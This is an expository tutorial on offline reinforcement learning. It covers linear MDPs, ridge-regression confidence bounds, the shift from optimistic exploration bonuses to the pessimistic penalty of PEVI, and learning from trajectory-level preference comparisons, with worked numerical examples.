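# From pessimistic value iteration in linear MDPs to trajectory-level preference learning

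## Offline reinforcement learning, linear models and comparison data

Offline reinforcement learning is the problem of learning to make a sequence of decisions from a fixed dataset of past decisions, without further interaction with the environment. The goal, as in reinforcement learning generally, is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Most reinforcement learning algorithms are online, meaning that they try an action, observe the result and adjust, usually in a simulator where bad decisions do no harm. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) points out that this is difficult when patients, students or customers are part of the environment. Accurate simulators of people are hard to build, and an algorithm that experiments on real people can harm them before it has learned much. Logs of past decisions, however, are plentiful. *Is Pessimism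 Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) gives electronic health records and recordings of human driving as examples.

Most of the theory assumes that such a log contains a reward after every action, but many logs do not. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, give examples of datasets that record only whether a proof was accepted, whether a patient recovered, or which of two completed attempts a person preferred. Pessimistic value iteration, a well-understood method for logs with a reward at every step, uses linear regression and a measure of how much data supports each prediction. Understanding what happens to this method when the log holds only preferences requires some vocabulary from decision processes, regression and the statistics of choice.

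### Decision processes and value functions

The standard model is a finite-horizon Markov decision process (MDP), which runs for $H$ steps, where $H$ is called the horizon. At step $h$, the decision-maker takes an action $a_h$ in state $s_h$ and receives a reward with mean $r_h(s_h,a_h)$ between 0 and 1. The next state $s_{h+1}$ is drawn from a probability distribution $P_h(\cdot\mid s_h,a_h)$. "Markov" means that this distribution depends on the current state and action but not on anything earlier. In a treatment programme of $H$ visits, the state might be the patient's test results, the action a dose, and the reward a health score at that visit.

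A policy $\pi$ assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to each state at each step. Following a policy from start to finish produces a trajectory $\tau=(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_H,a_H)$, the sequence of states and actions. The return of the trajectory is the sum of its rewards, $R(\tau)=\sum_{h=1}^H r_h(s_h,a_h)$, which lies between 0 and $H$. The value of the policy, $J(\pi)$, is its expected return from a fixed starting state, and an optimal policy $\pi^*$ has the highest value.

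It helps to cut the value up by step. The value function $V_h^\pi(s)$ is the expected sum of rewards from step $h$ onward, starting in state $s$ and following $\pi$. The Q-function $Q_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the action at step $h$ is $a$, whatever $\pi$ would have chosen, and $\pi$ takes over afterwards. The Bellman equation ties the two together:

$$Q_h^\pi(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V_{h+1}^\pi(s')\big],\qquad V_h^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)}\big[Q_h^\pi(s,a)\big],$$

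with $V_{H+1}^\pi=0$, since nothing happens after the last step. For the optimal policy, a maximum over actions replaces the average: $V_h^*(s)=\max_a Q_h^*(s,a)$.

Value iteration solves the optimal version by working backwards. At step $H$ there is no future, so $Q_H^*$ is just the reward. That gives $V_H^*$, which gives $Q_{H-1}^*$, and so on down to step 1. Suppose $H=2$, and the best available reward at step 2 is 1 in a "stable" state and 0.2 in an "unstable" one. At step 1, action A earns 0.5 and leads to the stable state with probability 0.3, so its Q-value is $0.5+0.3\times1+0.7\times0.2=0.94$. Action B earns only 0.1 but leads to the stable state with probability 0.9, so its Q-value is $0.1+0.9\times1+0.1\times0.2=1.02$, which makes it the better choice.

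All of this presumes that $P_h$ and $r_h$ are known. In offline learning they are not.

### Fixed data and coverage

An offline dataset usually consists of $n$ trajectories with rewards, recorded as triples $(s_h^i,a_h^i,r_h^i)$ for $i=1,\dots,n$ and $h=1,\dots,H$. Most papers assume that a single behaviour policy, such as a hospital's existing practice, generated the data. Jin, Yang and Wang let the people collecting the data choose actions arbitrarily, and even adapt them to earlier trajectories, as long as the rewards and next states follow the underlying process.

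The learner must produce a policy $\hat\pi$ from this dataset. Its suboptimality is $J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)$, the value of the best policy minus that of the learned one (some theorems replace $\pi^*$ with another comparison policy). A typical theorem gives an upper bound on the suboptimality that holds with high probability and shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so halving the bound takes four times as much data.

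For a given $n$, the size of the bound depends on coverage, which is how well the data represent what a given policy would do. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes offline coverage as "inherited, not constructed", because the learner has to use the data it is given, whereas an online learner can visit the states it knows too little about.

Poor coverage leaves gaps in the data and can also mislead the learner. Jin, Yang and Wang illustrate this with a bandit, a decision process with one state and one step. Suppose each observed reward is the action's true mean plus noise with standard deviation 1. The average of $N$ observations then has standard deviation $1/\sqrt N$, which is 0.1 after 100 trials and 0.5 after 4. If a good action with mean 0.5 is tried 100 times and a useless action with mean 0 is tried 4 times, the useless action will have the higher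 average about one time in six. With ten such useless actions, at least one will have a higher average than the good action about four times in five. A learner that picks the highest average therefore tends to favor rarely tried actions, because their averages vary the most. An online learner could discover the mistake with a few more trials, but an offline learner cannot collect them.

Theorems differ in how much coverage they assume. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) ranks the usual assumptions from strong to weak. The strongest requires the behaviour policy to have a positive chance of taking every action in every state that any policy could reach. The weakest requires only that the data include the states and actions that one optimal policy visits. The difference is large in practice. Hospital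 records, for example, will contain sensible doses for most kinds of patient, but nobody would expect them to contain every reckless dose. Theorists usually express coverage through a concentrability coefficient, a number that is smaller when coverage is better and that can be defined for single steps or whole trajectories. When the coefficient refers to the optimal policy, nobody can compute it exactly from the data, because that policy is unknown.

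One can estimate a new policy's value without value functions by averaging the returns of logged trajectories, with more weight on those the new policy would have been likely to produce, but this fails over long horizons. Jiang and Xie explain why with an example that has one state and two actions. If the logged actions were chosen by coin flips and the new policy is deterministic, a logged trajectory agrees with that policy at all $H$ steps with probability $2^{-H}$. For $H=20$ that is less than one in a million, so nearly every trajectory gets weight zero. Yet the problem is easy, because the log contains each action many times. The Bellman equation uses those observations one step at a time, which is why the theory relies on Q-functions.

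### Linear MDPs

If states are test results or images, the same state hardly ever appears twice, and no table of averages will do. The learner has to infer something about one state and action from experience with others. The linear MDP is the simplest model in which that works without approximation error. In the form that Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, use, the learner knows a feature map $\phi$ that turns each state-action pair into a vector $\phi(s,a)\in\mathbb{R}^d$. For each step $h$ there exist an unknown vector $\theta_h\in\mathbb{R}^d$ and $d$ unknown signed measures $\mu_h=(\mu_h^{(1)},\dots,\mu_h^{(d)})$ over the states (a signed measure is like a probability distribution, except that it may take negative values and need not sum to one) such that

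$$P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\mu_h(s')\rangle,\qquad r_h(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\theta_h\rangle .$$

They also fix the scale by requiring $\|\phi(s,a)\|\le 1$, $\|\theta_h\|\le\sqrt d$ and $\|\mu_h(\mathcal S)\|\le\sqrt d$, where $\mathcal S$ is the state space.

One can picture the definition in terms of $d$ prototypes, each with its own distribution over next states and its own reward. If the coordinates of $\phi(s,a)$ are non-negative and sum to one, taking action $a$ in state $s$ is like drawing a prototype at random with those probabilities. An ordinary finite MDP also fits the definition if every state-action pair gets its own coordinate, so that $d$ is the number of pairs and $\phi(s,a)$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. But then nothing learned about one pair applies to another, so the model is only useful when $d$ is much smaller than the number of pairs.

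The pay-off is that the Q-function of every policy is linear in the features. Substitute the definition into the Bellman equation:

$$Q_h^\pi(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\theta_h\rangle+\int V_{h+1}^\pi(s')\,\langle\phi(s,a),d\mu_h(s')\rangle=\Big\langle\phi(s,a),\ \theta_h+\int V_{h+1}^\pi(s')\,d\mu_h(s')\Big\rangle .$$

The right-hand entry of the last inner product is a vector $w_h^\pi$ that does not depend on $s$ or $a$, so $Q_h^\pi(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),w_h^\pi\rangle$. Neither the policy nor $V_{h+1}^\pi$ has to be linear. If $V_{h+1}^\pi$ is replaced by any bounded function of the next state, even a rough estimate computed from data that is not the value function of any policy, reward plus expected next value is still linear in $\phi$. A learner can therefore run value iteration with $d$ numbers per step instead of a table over all states.

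Linearity is a strong assumption, as Jin, Wang and colleagues acknowledge, but they also show that there is little room to weaken it. Under mild conditions on a finite state space, the Bellman equation turns linear functions into linear functions for every policy only if the transitions are linear in the features. Their own online algorithm tolerates small departures from linearity. When transitions and rewards are within $\zeta$ of linear, its suboptimality bound grows by an amount of order $\zeta dH^2$, up to logarithmic factors. Even under exact linearity, the measures $\mu_h$ can have infinitely many degrees of freedom, and no finite dataset can determine them. The learner does not need to estimate them because value iteration uses only the expected next value, which is described by $d$ coefficients.

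### Ridge regression and the elliptical norm

Suppose the backward recursion has reached step $h$ and already has an estimate $\hat V_{h+1}$. Each logged trajectory supplies one noisy observation of the quantity that the learner wants at step $h$, namely the target $y_i=r_h^i+\hat V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^i)$, together with the feature vector $\phi_i=\phi(s_h^i,a_h^i)$. Ridge regression picks the weights that minimise the squared error plus a charge for large weights:

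$$\hat w_h=\arg\min_{w\in\mathbb{R}^d}\ \sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-\phi_i^\top w\big)^2+\lambda\|w\|^2 .$$

Setting the gradient to zero gives a closed form,

$$\hat w_h=\Lambda_h^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_i\,y_i,\qquad \Lambda_h=\lambda I+\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_i\phi_i^\top .$$

The matrix $\Lambda_h$ is the regularised data covariance matrix. It measures how often and how strongly the logged feature vectors point in each direction. The term $\lambda I$, with $\lambda>0$, makes $\Lambda_h$ invertible even if some directions never occur in the data.

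How far off is the prediction $\phi^\top\hat w_h$ for some new feature vector $\phi$? Write $y_i=\phi_i^\top w+\varepsilon_i$, where $w$ is the true weight vector and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. A line of algebra gives $\hat w_h-w=\Lambda_h^{-1}\big(\sum_i\phi_i\varepsilon_i-\lambda w\big)$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\big|\phi^\top(\hat w_h-w)\big|\ \le\ \|\phi\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}\Big(\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_i\varepsilon_i\Big\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}+\sqrt\lambda\,\|w\|\Big),\qquad \|\phi\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}=\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi}\,.$$

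The quantity $\|\phi\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$ is called the elliptical norm of $\phi$ because the vectors that share a given norm form an ellipse (in higher dimensions, an ellipsoid). The bracket on the right is one number for the whole regression and does not depend on $\phi$, so only the elliptical norm distinguishes a well-supported prediction from a shaky one. Bounding the bracket takes some care because $\hat V_{h+1}$ comes from the same data, so the noise terms are not independent of it.

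A small example shows how it behaves. Let there be two actions, with features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which appear 100 and 4 times in the data, and let $\lambda=1$. Then

$$\Lambda=\begin{pmatrix}101&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \|(1,0)\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{101}}\approx0.10,\qquad \|(0,1)\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt5}\approx0.45 .$$

These are close to the standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5 from the bandit above, and differ slightly because of $\lambda$. Jin, Wang and colleagues suggest interpreting the inverse square of the norm as the effective number of samples in the direction $\phi$, which is 101 for the first action and 5 for the second. Unlike a plain count, this number is informative even for an action that was never taken. A third action with features $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ has norm $\sqrt{(1/101+1/5)/2}\approx0.32$, equivalent to between nine and ten observations, although all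 the data come from the other two actions. Most of its uncertainty comes from the coordinate with less data.

### Comparisons of whole trajectories

So far each record has included a reward for every step. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare this kind of data with data that give only the total reward for each trajectory, and treat comparison data as an extension of the total-reward case.

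| Kind of data | One record | What it holds about reward |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step rewards | $(s_1,a_1,r_1,\dots,s_H,a_H,r_H)$ | $H$ numbers per trajectory |
| Trajectory totals | $(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_H,a_H,R)$ | one number per trajectory |
| Comparisons | two trajectories $\tau,\tau'$ and a label $y\in\{0,1\}$ | one binary judgement per pair |

To learn from comparisons one needs an assumption about how judgements relate to returns. Nearly all the theory uses the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a model of paired comparisons, and the Elo ratings of chess players are a rescaled version of it. For trajectories, the model makes the probability that a judge prefers $\tau$ to $\tau'$ a logistic function of the difference in returns:

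$$\Pr(y=1\mid\tau,\tau')=\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{e^{R(\tau)}+e^{R(\tau')}}=\sigma\big(R(\tau)-R(\tau')\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

If one three-step trajectory has rewards 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and another has rewards 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7, their returns are 2.4 and 1.4. The returns differ by 1, so the judge prefers the first trajectory with probability $\sigma(1)\approx0.73$. In the remaining 27 per cent of cases, the label favours the trajectory with the lower return. The probability would be the same if the first trajectory had earned 0.8 at every step, since its return would still be 2.4.

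The model can be tested against real judges. If A beats B with probability 0.73 and B beats C with probability 0.73, the differences in return add up, and A must beat C with probability $\sigma(2)\approx0.88$. The model does not fit judges whose preferences are cyclic or depend on something other than the sum of rewards. The curve also flattens at the ends. A difference in return of 5 gives a probability of 0.993 and a difference of 6 gives 0.998, so it takes many comparisons to tell the two apart. Small changes in return take fewer comparisons to detect when the difference is near zero.

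Linear rewards turn the problem back into a regression. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that $r(s,a)=\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$ with the same $\theta$ at every step. The difference in returns is then $\theta^\top x$, where

$$x=\sum_{h}\phi(s_h,a_h)-\sum_{h}\phi(s_h',a_h')$$

is the trajectory feature difference, the summed features of one trajectory minus those of the other. Fitting $\theta$ to the labels is logistic regression on $x$. (A linear MDP allows a separate $\theta_h$ at each step. The same trick works if one lays the $H$ feature vectors end to end, at the price of $Hd$ unknown coefficients in place of $d$.) A covariance matrix appears again too, this time with the products $xx^\top$ where $\phi_i\phi_i^\top$ used to be.

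That substitution changes which things the data can settle. Go back to the two actions with features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and suppose the data consist of 104 comparisons of one with the other. Every $x$ is $(1,-1)$ or its negative, and with $\lambda=1$

$$\Lambda=\begin{pmatrix}105&-104\\-104&105\end{pmatrix}.$$

The difference $(1,-1)$ has elliptical norm $\sqrt{2/209}\approx0.10$, but each action taken alone has norm $\sqrt{105/209}\approx0.71$, and no number of further comparisons would bring that below $\sqrt{1/2}$. The labels can be used to estimate which action is better and by how much, but not how good either one is, because adding the same constant to all returns does not change any preference probability. Zhu and colleagues remove this ambiguity by requiring the coordinates of $\theta$ to sum to zero. As Ren and Xie note, the missing constant does not matter for choosing a policy,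 because it raises or lowers the value of all policies equally. Separate rewards for each step introduce a further ambiguity, since adding a constant to every reward at step 1 and subtracting it from every reward at step 2 leaves all returns unchanged. Comparisons of whole trajectories therefore cannot fully recover per-step rewards.

Pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), the algorithm of Jin, Yang and Wang, runs the backward recursion with ridge regression and subtracts a multiple of the elliptical norm from the estimate at each step. Each regression target includes the observed reward $r_h^i$, which comparison data lacks. A learner can still study the transitions from the logged states and actions, but its only information about reward is one noisy binary label per pair of trajectories, based on the difference between two sums of $H$ terms. This raises the questions of whether the learner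 can still compute a lower confidence bound from an elliptical norm, and if so, of which vector; whether it still makes sense to subtract a penalty at every step, or only once for a whole policy; and how many more trajectories the learner needs to reach the same suboptimality. According to Jia and colleagues, the conventional view is that trajectory-level feedback is fundamentally harder to learn from, because the data would have to cover whole trajectories and not just single steps.

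## 2011 to 2021: the exploration bonus becomes a penalty

The error bound for ridge regression multiplies the elliptical norm by a factor containing the accumulated noise, $\|\sum_i\phi_i\varepsilon_i\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}$. Using this product as a penalty requires a numerical bound on that factor. Research on online learning produced a good bound in 2011, but learners in that setting added the product to their estimates to decide what to explore. In 2020, Jin, Yang and Wang used the product as a penalty by subtracting it from the estimates.

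### A confidence bound for adaptively collected data

In a linear bandit, a learner repeatedly picks an action with a known feature vector $\phi_i$ and receives the reward $\phi_i^\top w+\varepsilon_i$, where $w$ is unknown and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Textbook regression theory gives a confidence interval when all the actions are fixed in advance, but a bandit learner picks each action based on earlier rewards, so its actions depend on the noise in those rewards. For example, if a learner abandons an action after one unlucky reward, its average for that action stays too low.

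Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, proved a bound that holds despite this dependence. In the published version, *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, they name several earlier papers that had gone wrong by overlooking it. Their main assumption is that the noise is conditionally sub-Gaussian with scale $\rho$, which means that $\mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma\varepsilon_i}\mid\text{past}]\le e^{\gamma^2\rho^2/2}$ for every number $\gamma$. Normal noise with standard deviation $\rho$ qualifies, and so does any mean-zero noise confined to an interval of length $2\rho$. Write $\Lambda_n=\lambda I+\sum_{i\le n}\phi_i\phi_i^\top$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $n$ at once,

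$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_i\varepsilon_i\Big\|_{\Lambda_n^{-1}}\ \le\ \rho\sqrt{2\log\frac{\det(\Lambda_n)^{1/2}}{\delta\,\det(\lambda I)^{1/2}}}\ \le\ \rho\sqrt{2\log\frac1\delta+d\log\Big(1+\frac{n}{d\lambda}\Big)}\,.$$

The second inequality assumes $\|\phi_i\|\le1$. The bound is called "self-normalized" because the matrix defining the norm on the left comes from the same data as the noise sum. Up to logarithmic factors, the right-hand side is of order $\rho\sqrt d$, regardless of the number of observations.

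The proof is short. Take $\rho=1$, let $S_n$ be the noise sum, and fix any vector $v$. Consider

$$M_n(v)=\prod_{i=1}^n\exp\Big(\varepsilon_i\,v^\top\phi_i-\tfrac12(v^\top\phi_i)^2\Big).$$

The learner chooses $\phi_i$ before the noise $\varepsilon_i$ occurs, so the sub-Gaussian condition applies with $\gamma=v^\top\phi_i$, and each factor has conditional mean at most 1. Hence $\mathbb{E}[M_n(v)]\le1$. The most informative choice of $v$ would be the one that points along the noise, but that choice depends on the noise, and the argument needs a fixed $v$. The way round this, which goes back to Robbins and Siegmund in 1970, is to average $M_n(v)$ over a normal distribution of $v$ with covariance $\lambda^{-1}I$. The integral has a closed form,

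$$\bar M_n=\Big(\frac{\det(\lambda I)}{\det\Lambda_n}\Big)^{1/2}\exp\Big(\tfrac12\|S_n\|_{\Lambda_n^{-1}}^2\Big),$$

and its mean is still at most 1. By Markov's inequality, $\bar M_n$ exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Taking logarithms gives the bound for one $n$. To cover every $n$, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues apply the same argument at the first moment when the bound fails.

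Together with the earlier inequality, this yields a confidence interval for any prediction:

$$|\phi^\top(\hat w-w)|\le\beta\,\|\phi\|_{\Lambda_n^{-1}},\qquad \beta=\rho\sqrt{2\log\frac{\det(\Lambda_n)^{1/2}}{\delta\det(\lambda I)^{1/2}}}+\sqrt\lambda\,\|w\| .$$

In the example with two actions tried 100 and 4 times, $\det\Lambda=101\times5=505$. With $\lambda=\rho=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the square root is about 3.5. If the true means are 0.5 and 0, then $\|w\|=0.5$ and $\beta\approx4.0$, so the margins are 0.40 for the first action and 1.79 for the second. The first margin is twice that of an ordinary 95 per cent interval for the mean of 100 observations, which is 0.20. But the wider interval holds for all actions and sample sizes at once, under any rule for choosing actions.

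Later papers give variants of this bound. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* (2020) gives one that is tighter when the noise has small variance, and *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) concerns noise that is not sub-Gaussian.

### The bonus in online learning

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used the interval for exploration. Their learner picks the action with the highest upper confidence bound, $\phi^\top\hat w+\beta\|\phi\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}$. The second term is the bonus, and the rule is known as optimism in the face of uncertainty. An action can have a high upper bound because it is good or because there is little data about it. In the second case, trying the action supplies the missing data.

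The determinant also shows why the learner cannot go on being wrong for long. Each new observation multiplies it by a factor that depends on the elliptical norm of the action just taken:

$$\det\Lambda_i=\det\Lambda_{i-1}\,\big(1+\|\phi_i\|_{\Lambda_{i-1}^{-1}}^2\big).$$

The determinant can grow by a factor of at most $(1+n/(d\lambda))^d$ in total. So for $\lambda\ge1$, the squared norms of the actions taken sum to at most $2d\log(1+n/(d\lambda))$, and the average squared norm falls roughly like $d/n$. The learner's regret, the sum of its suboptimalities over all rounds, is then of order $d\sqrt n$ up to logarithmic factors. In a two-dimensional simulation over 10,000 rounds, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues found that their narrower intervals cut regret by about an order of magnitude compared with an earlier algorithm of the same type.

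Jin, Wang and colleagues brought the bonus to linear MDPs with an algorithm called optimistic least-squares value iteration. Before each $H$-step episode, the algorithm runs the backward recursion on all the data so far. At every step it fits the ridge regression, adds $\beta\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$ to the estimate and caps the result at $H$, the largest possible return. It then follows the greedy policy for one episode and adds the result to the data. The theorem takes $\beta$ of order $dH$ and bounds total regret over $n$ episodes by order $\sqrt{d^3H^4n}$ up to logarithms, or $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt n$ per episode on average. The bound does not depend on the number of states. They say that naively applying bandit algorithms to this setting would have given regret exponential in $H$.

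### Why the greedy policy fails on fixed data

Before 2020, most theorems on offline learning, where a policy is learned from fixed data, assumed that the data covered every policy, for instance by bounding a worst-case concentrability coefficient over all states and actions. Jin, Yang and Wang object that such assumptions often fail in practice.

The assumptions also make the guarantees depend on irrelevant actions. Suppose a dataset covers two reasonable treatments well, and someone adds an absurd third treatment to the permitted actions. No doctor ever used it, so uniform coverage fails and the theorem no longer applies, even though the data on the reasonable treatments are unchanged. Ideally, a guarantee would depend only on how well the data cover a good policy.

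To find out what stands in the way, Jin, Yang and Wang split the suboptimality of a learned policy into three terms. Let $\mathbb B_h$ be the Bellman operator, which turns a function of the next state into reward plus expected next value: $(\mathbb B_hV)(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)}[V(s')]$. Suppose an algorithm has produced estimates $\hat Q_h$, a policy $\hat\pi$, and values $\hat V_h(s)$ that average $\hat Q_h(s,\cdot)$ over the actions of $\hat\pi$. Its error at step $h$ is

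$$\iota_h(s,a)=(\mathbb B_h\hat V_{h+1})(s,a)-\hat Q_h(s,a),$$

which is positive where the algorithm underestimates and negative where it overestimates. Then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{-\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h(s_h,a_h)]}_{\text{spurious correlation}}+\underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_h(s_h,a_h)]}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}}+\underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\langle\hat Q_h(s_h,\cdot),\pi_h^*(\cdot\mid s_h)-\hat\pi_h(\cdot\mid s_h)\rangle\big]}_{\text{optimization error}} .$$

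Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over the trajectories that policy $\pi$ would produce, treating the estimates as fixed.

The identity follows from the Bellman equation. Write the suboptimality as $(V_1^{\pi^*}-\hat V_1)+(\hat V_1-V_1^{\hat\pi})$ at the starting state. For the second difference, $\hat Q_h=\mathbb B_h\hat V_{h+1}-\iota_h$ and $Q_h^{\hat\pi}=\mathbb B_hV_{h+1}^{\hat\pi}$, so

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)-Q_h^{\hat\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\hat V_{h+1}(s')-V_{h+1}^{\hat\pi}(s')\big]-\iota_h(s,a).$$

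The gap at step $h$ equals the expected gap at step $h+1$ minus the error at step $h$. Unrolling this from step 1 to step $H$ gives the spurious correlation. Unrolling the first difference along $\pi^*$ gives the intrinsic uncertainty plus the optimization error. The optimization error appears because $\hat V_h$ averages $\hat Q_h$ over the actions of $\hat\pi$ rather than those of $\pi^*$.

If $\hat\pi$ is greedy, the optimization error is zero or negative, since no policy scores higher on $\hat Q_h$. The intrinsic uncertainty concerns a policy that does not depend on the data, so positive and negative errors can cancel along its path. They do not cancel in the spurious correlation, because the learner chose $\hat\pi$ using $\hat Q_h$ and therefore tends to go where $\hat Q_h$ is too high.

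The bandit from the previous section shows how large this effect can be. It has one good action with mean 0.5 and ten useless ones that were rarely tried. Each sample average is unbiased, but the largest of the eleven has an expected value of about 0.8. The action with the largest average is usually a useless one, so its true mean is only about 0.1 in expectation. The spurious correlation is the difference, about 0.7. The intrinsic uncertainty is zero in expectation, and the optimization error is about $0.5-0.8=-0.3$. The three terms add up to 0.4, almost all the available reward.

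The problem gets worse with more than one step, because the inflated maximum at step $h+1$ becomes part of the regression target at step $h$, where the greedy policy selects among estimates that already contain it. *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in neural networks, where overestimates for actions that the data hardly cover can grow until training diverges.

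### Pessimistic value iteration

PEVI is the optimistic algorithm with the sign of the bonus reversed, and it runs once instead of once per episode. Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang worked on both. The input is a dataset of $n$ trajectories with rewards, together with a regularisation parameter $\lambda$ and a multiplier $\beta$. Set $\hat V_{H+1}=0$. Then, for $h=H,H-1,\dots,1$:

1. Fit the ridge regression of $r_h^i+\hat V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^i)$ on $\phi(s_h^i,a_h^i)$. This gives the weights $\hat w_h$ and the matrix $\Lambda_h$.
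2. Compute the penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)=\beta\,\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$ and subtract it: $\bar Q_h(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\hat w_h-\Gamma_h(s,a)$.
3. Truncate the result to the range of possible values. Anything below 0 becomes 0, and anything above $H-h+1$, the most that the remaining steps can pay, becomes $H-h+1$. Call the result $\hat Q_h$.
4. Let $\hat\pi_h(s)$ be the action with the largest $\hat Q_h(s,a)$, and let $\hat V_h(s)$ be that largest value.

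The output is the policy $\hat\pi=(\hat\pi_1,\dots,\hat\pi_H)$. Because $\hat V_h$ already includes the penalty, the regression at step $h-1$ passes it on to earlier decisions.

If, in a single step, the two actions with norms 0.10 and 0.45 have estimates of 0.6 and 0.8, the greedy choice is the second action. With $\beta=1$ the lower bounds are $0.6-0.10=0.50$ and $0.8-0.45=0.35$, so PEVI picks the first. An optimistic learner would compare the upper bounds, 0.70 and 1.25, and try the second action, which makes sense if it can observe the result and adjust. With the multiplier of 4.0 from the 2011 bound, the lower bounds are 0.20 and, after truncation, 0. PEVI still picks the first action, but its lower bound is closer to zero. If a multiplier is so large that all the lower bounds fall to zero, the greedy step can't distinguish between the actions.

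The penalty at a later step can also change an earlier decision. In the two-step example of the previous section, action B (Q-value 1.02) was better than action A (0.94) because it usually leads to the stable state. Suppose the estimates are exactly right, but the dataset contains few visits to the stable state, so the penalties at step 2 are 0.4 there and 0.05 in the unstable state. PEVI then values the two states at $1-0.4=0.6$ and $0.2-0.05=0.15$. With no penalty at step 1, A scores $0.5+0.3\times0.6+0.7\times0.15=0.785$ and B scores $0.1+0.9\times0.6+0.1\times0.15=0.655$. PEVI therefore chooses A, whose true Q-value is 0.08 lower.

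### Why subtracting works

The main theorem holds for any MDP, linear or not, and any penalty that is large enough. Let $\hat{\mathbb B}_h\hat V_{h+1}$ be the algorithm's estimate of $\mathbb B_h\hat V_{h+1}$ before it subtracts anything (for PEVI, the regression prediction). Call the penalty valid if, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\big|(\hat{\mathbb B}_h\hat V_{h+1})(s,a)-(\mathbb B_h\hat V_{h+1})(s,a)\big|\le\Gamma_h(s,a)\qquad\text{for all }s,a,h .$$

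Let $U(\pi)$ be the expected total of the penalties $\Gamma_1,\dots,\Gamma_H$ along the path of a policy $\pi$. Jin, Yang and Wang prove that, whenever the inequalities above hold,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ 2\,U(\pi^*).$$

The proof consists in showing that $0\le\iota_h\le2\Gamma_h$ everywhere.

For the lower limit, suppose first that $\bar Q_h(s,a)$ is negative. Truncation sets $\hat Q_h(s,a)=0$, and then $\iota_h=\mathbb B_h\hat V_{h+1}\ge0$, since rewards and truncated values are never negative. If $\bar Q_h(s,a)$ is not negative, truncation can only lower it, so

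$$\iota_h\ \ge\ \mathbb B_h\hat V_{h+1}-\bar Q_h=\big(\mathbb B_h\hat V_{h+1}-\hat{\mathbb B}_h\hat V_{h+1}\big)+\Gamma_h\ \ge\ 0 .$$

For the upper limit, validity gives $\bar Q_h\le\mathbb B_h\hat V_{h+1}\le H-h+1$. The cap therefore never applies, and truncation can only raise $\bar Q_h$. Hence

$$\iota_h\ \le\ \mathbb B_h\hat V_{h+1}-\bar Q_h=\big(\mathbb B_h\hat V_{h+1}-\hat{\mathbb B}_h\hat V_{h+1}\big)+\Gamma_h\ \le\ 2\Gamma_h .$$

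Under these limits, the spurious correlation term in the decomposition is minus a sum of non-negative errors, so it is at most zero whichever states $\hat\pi$ visits. The optimization error is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ is greedy. That leaves the intrinsic uncertainty, which is at most twice the expected penalty along the trajectories of $\pi^*$.

The same calculation explains why online learners add the term that offline learners subtract. The table compares the choices for a valid $\Gamma_h$ and a greedy policy.

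| Estimate the learner maximises | Range of the error $\iota_h$ | Bound on suboptimality |
|---|---|---|
| Regression alone | $-\Gamma_h$ to $\Gamma_h$ | $U(\hat\pi)+U(\pi^*)$ |
| Regression plus bonus | $-2\Gamma_h$ to $0$ | $2\,U(\hat\pi)$ |
| Regression minus penalty | $0$ to $2\Gamma_h$ | $2\,U(\pi^*)$ |

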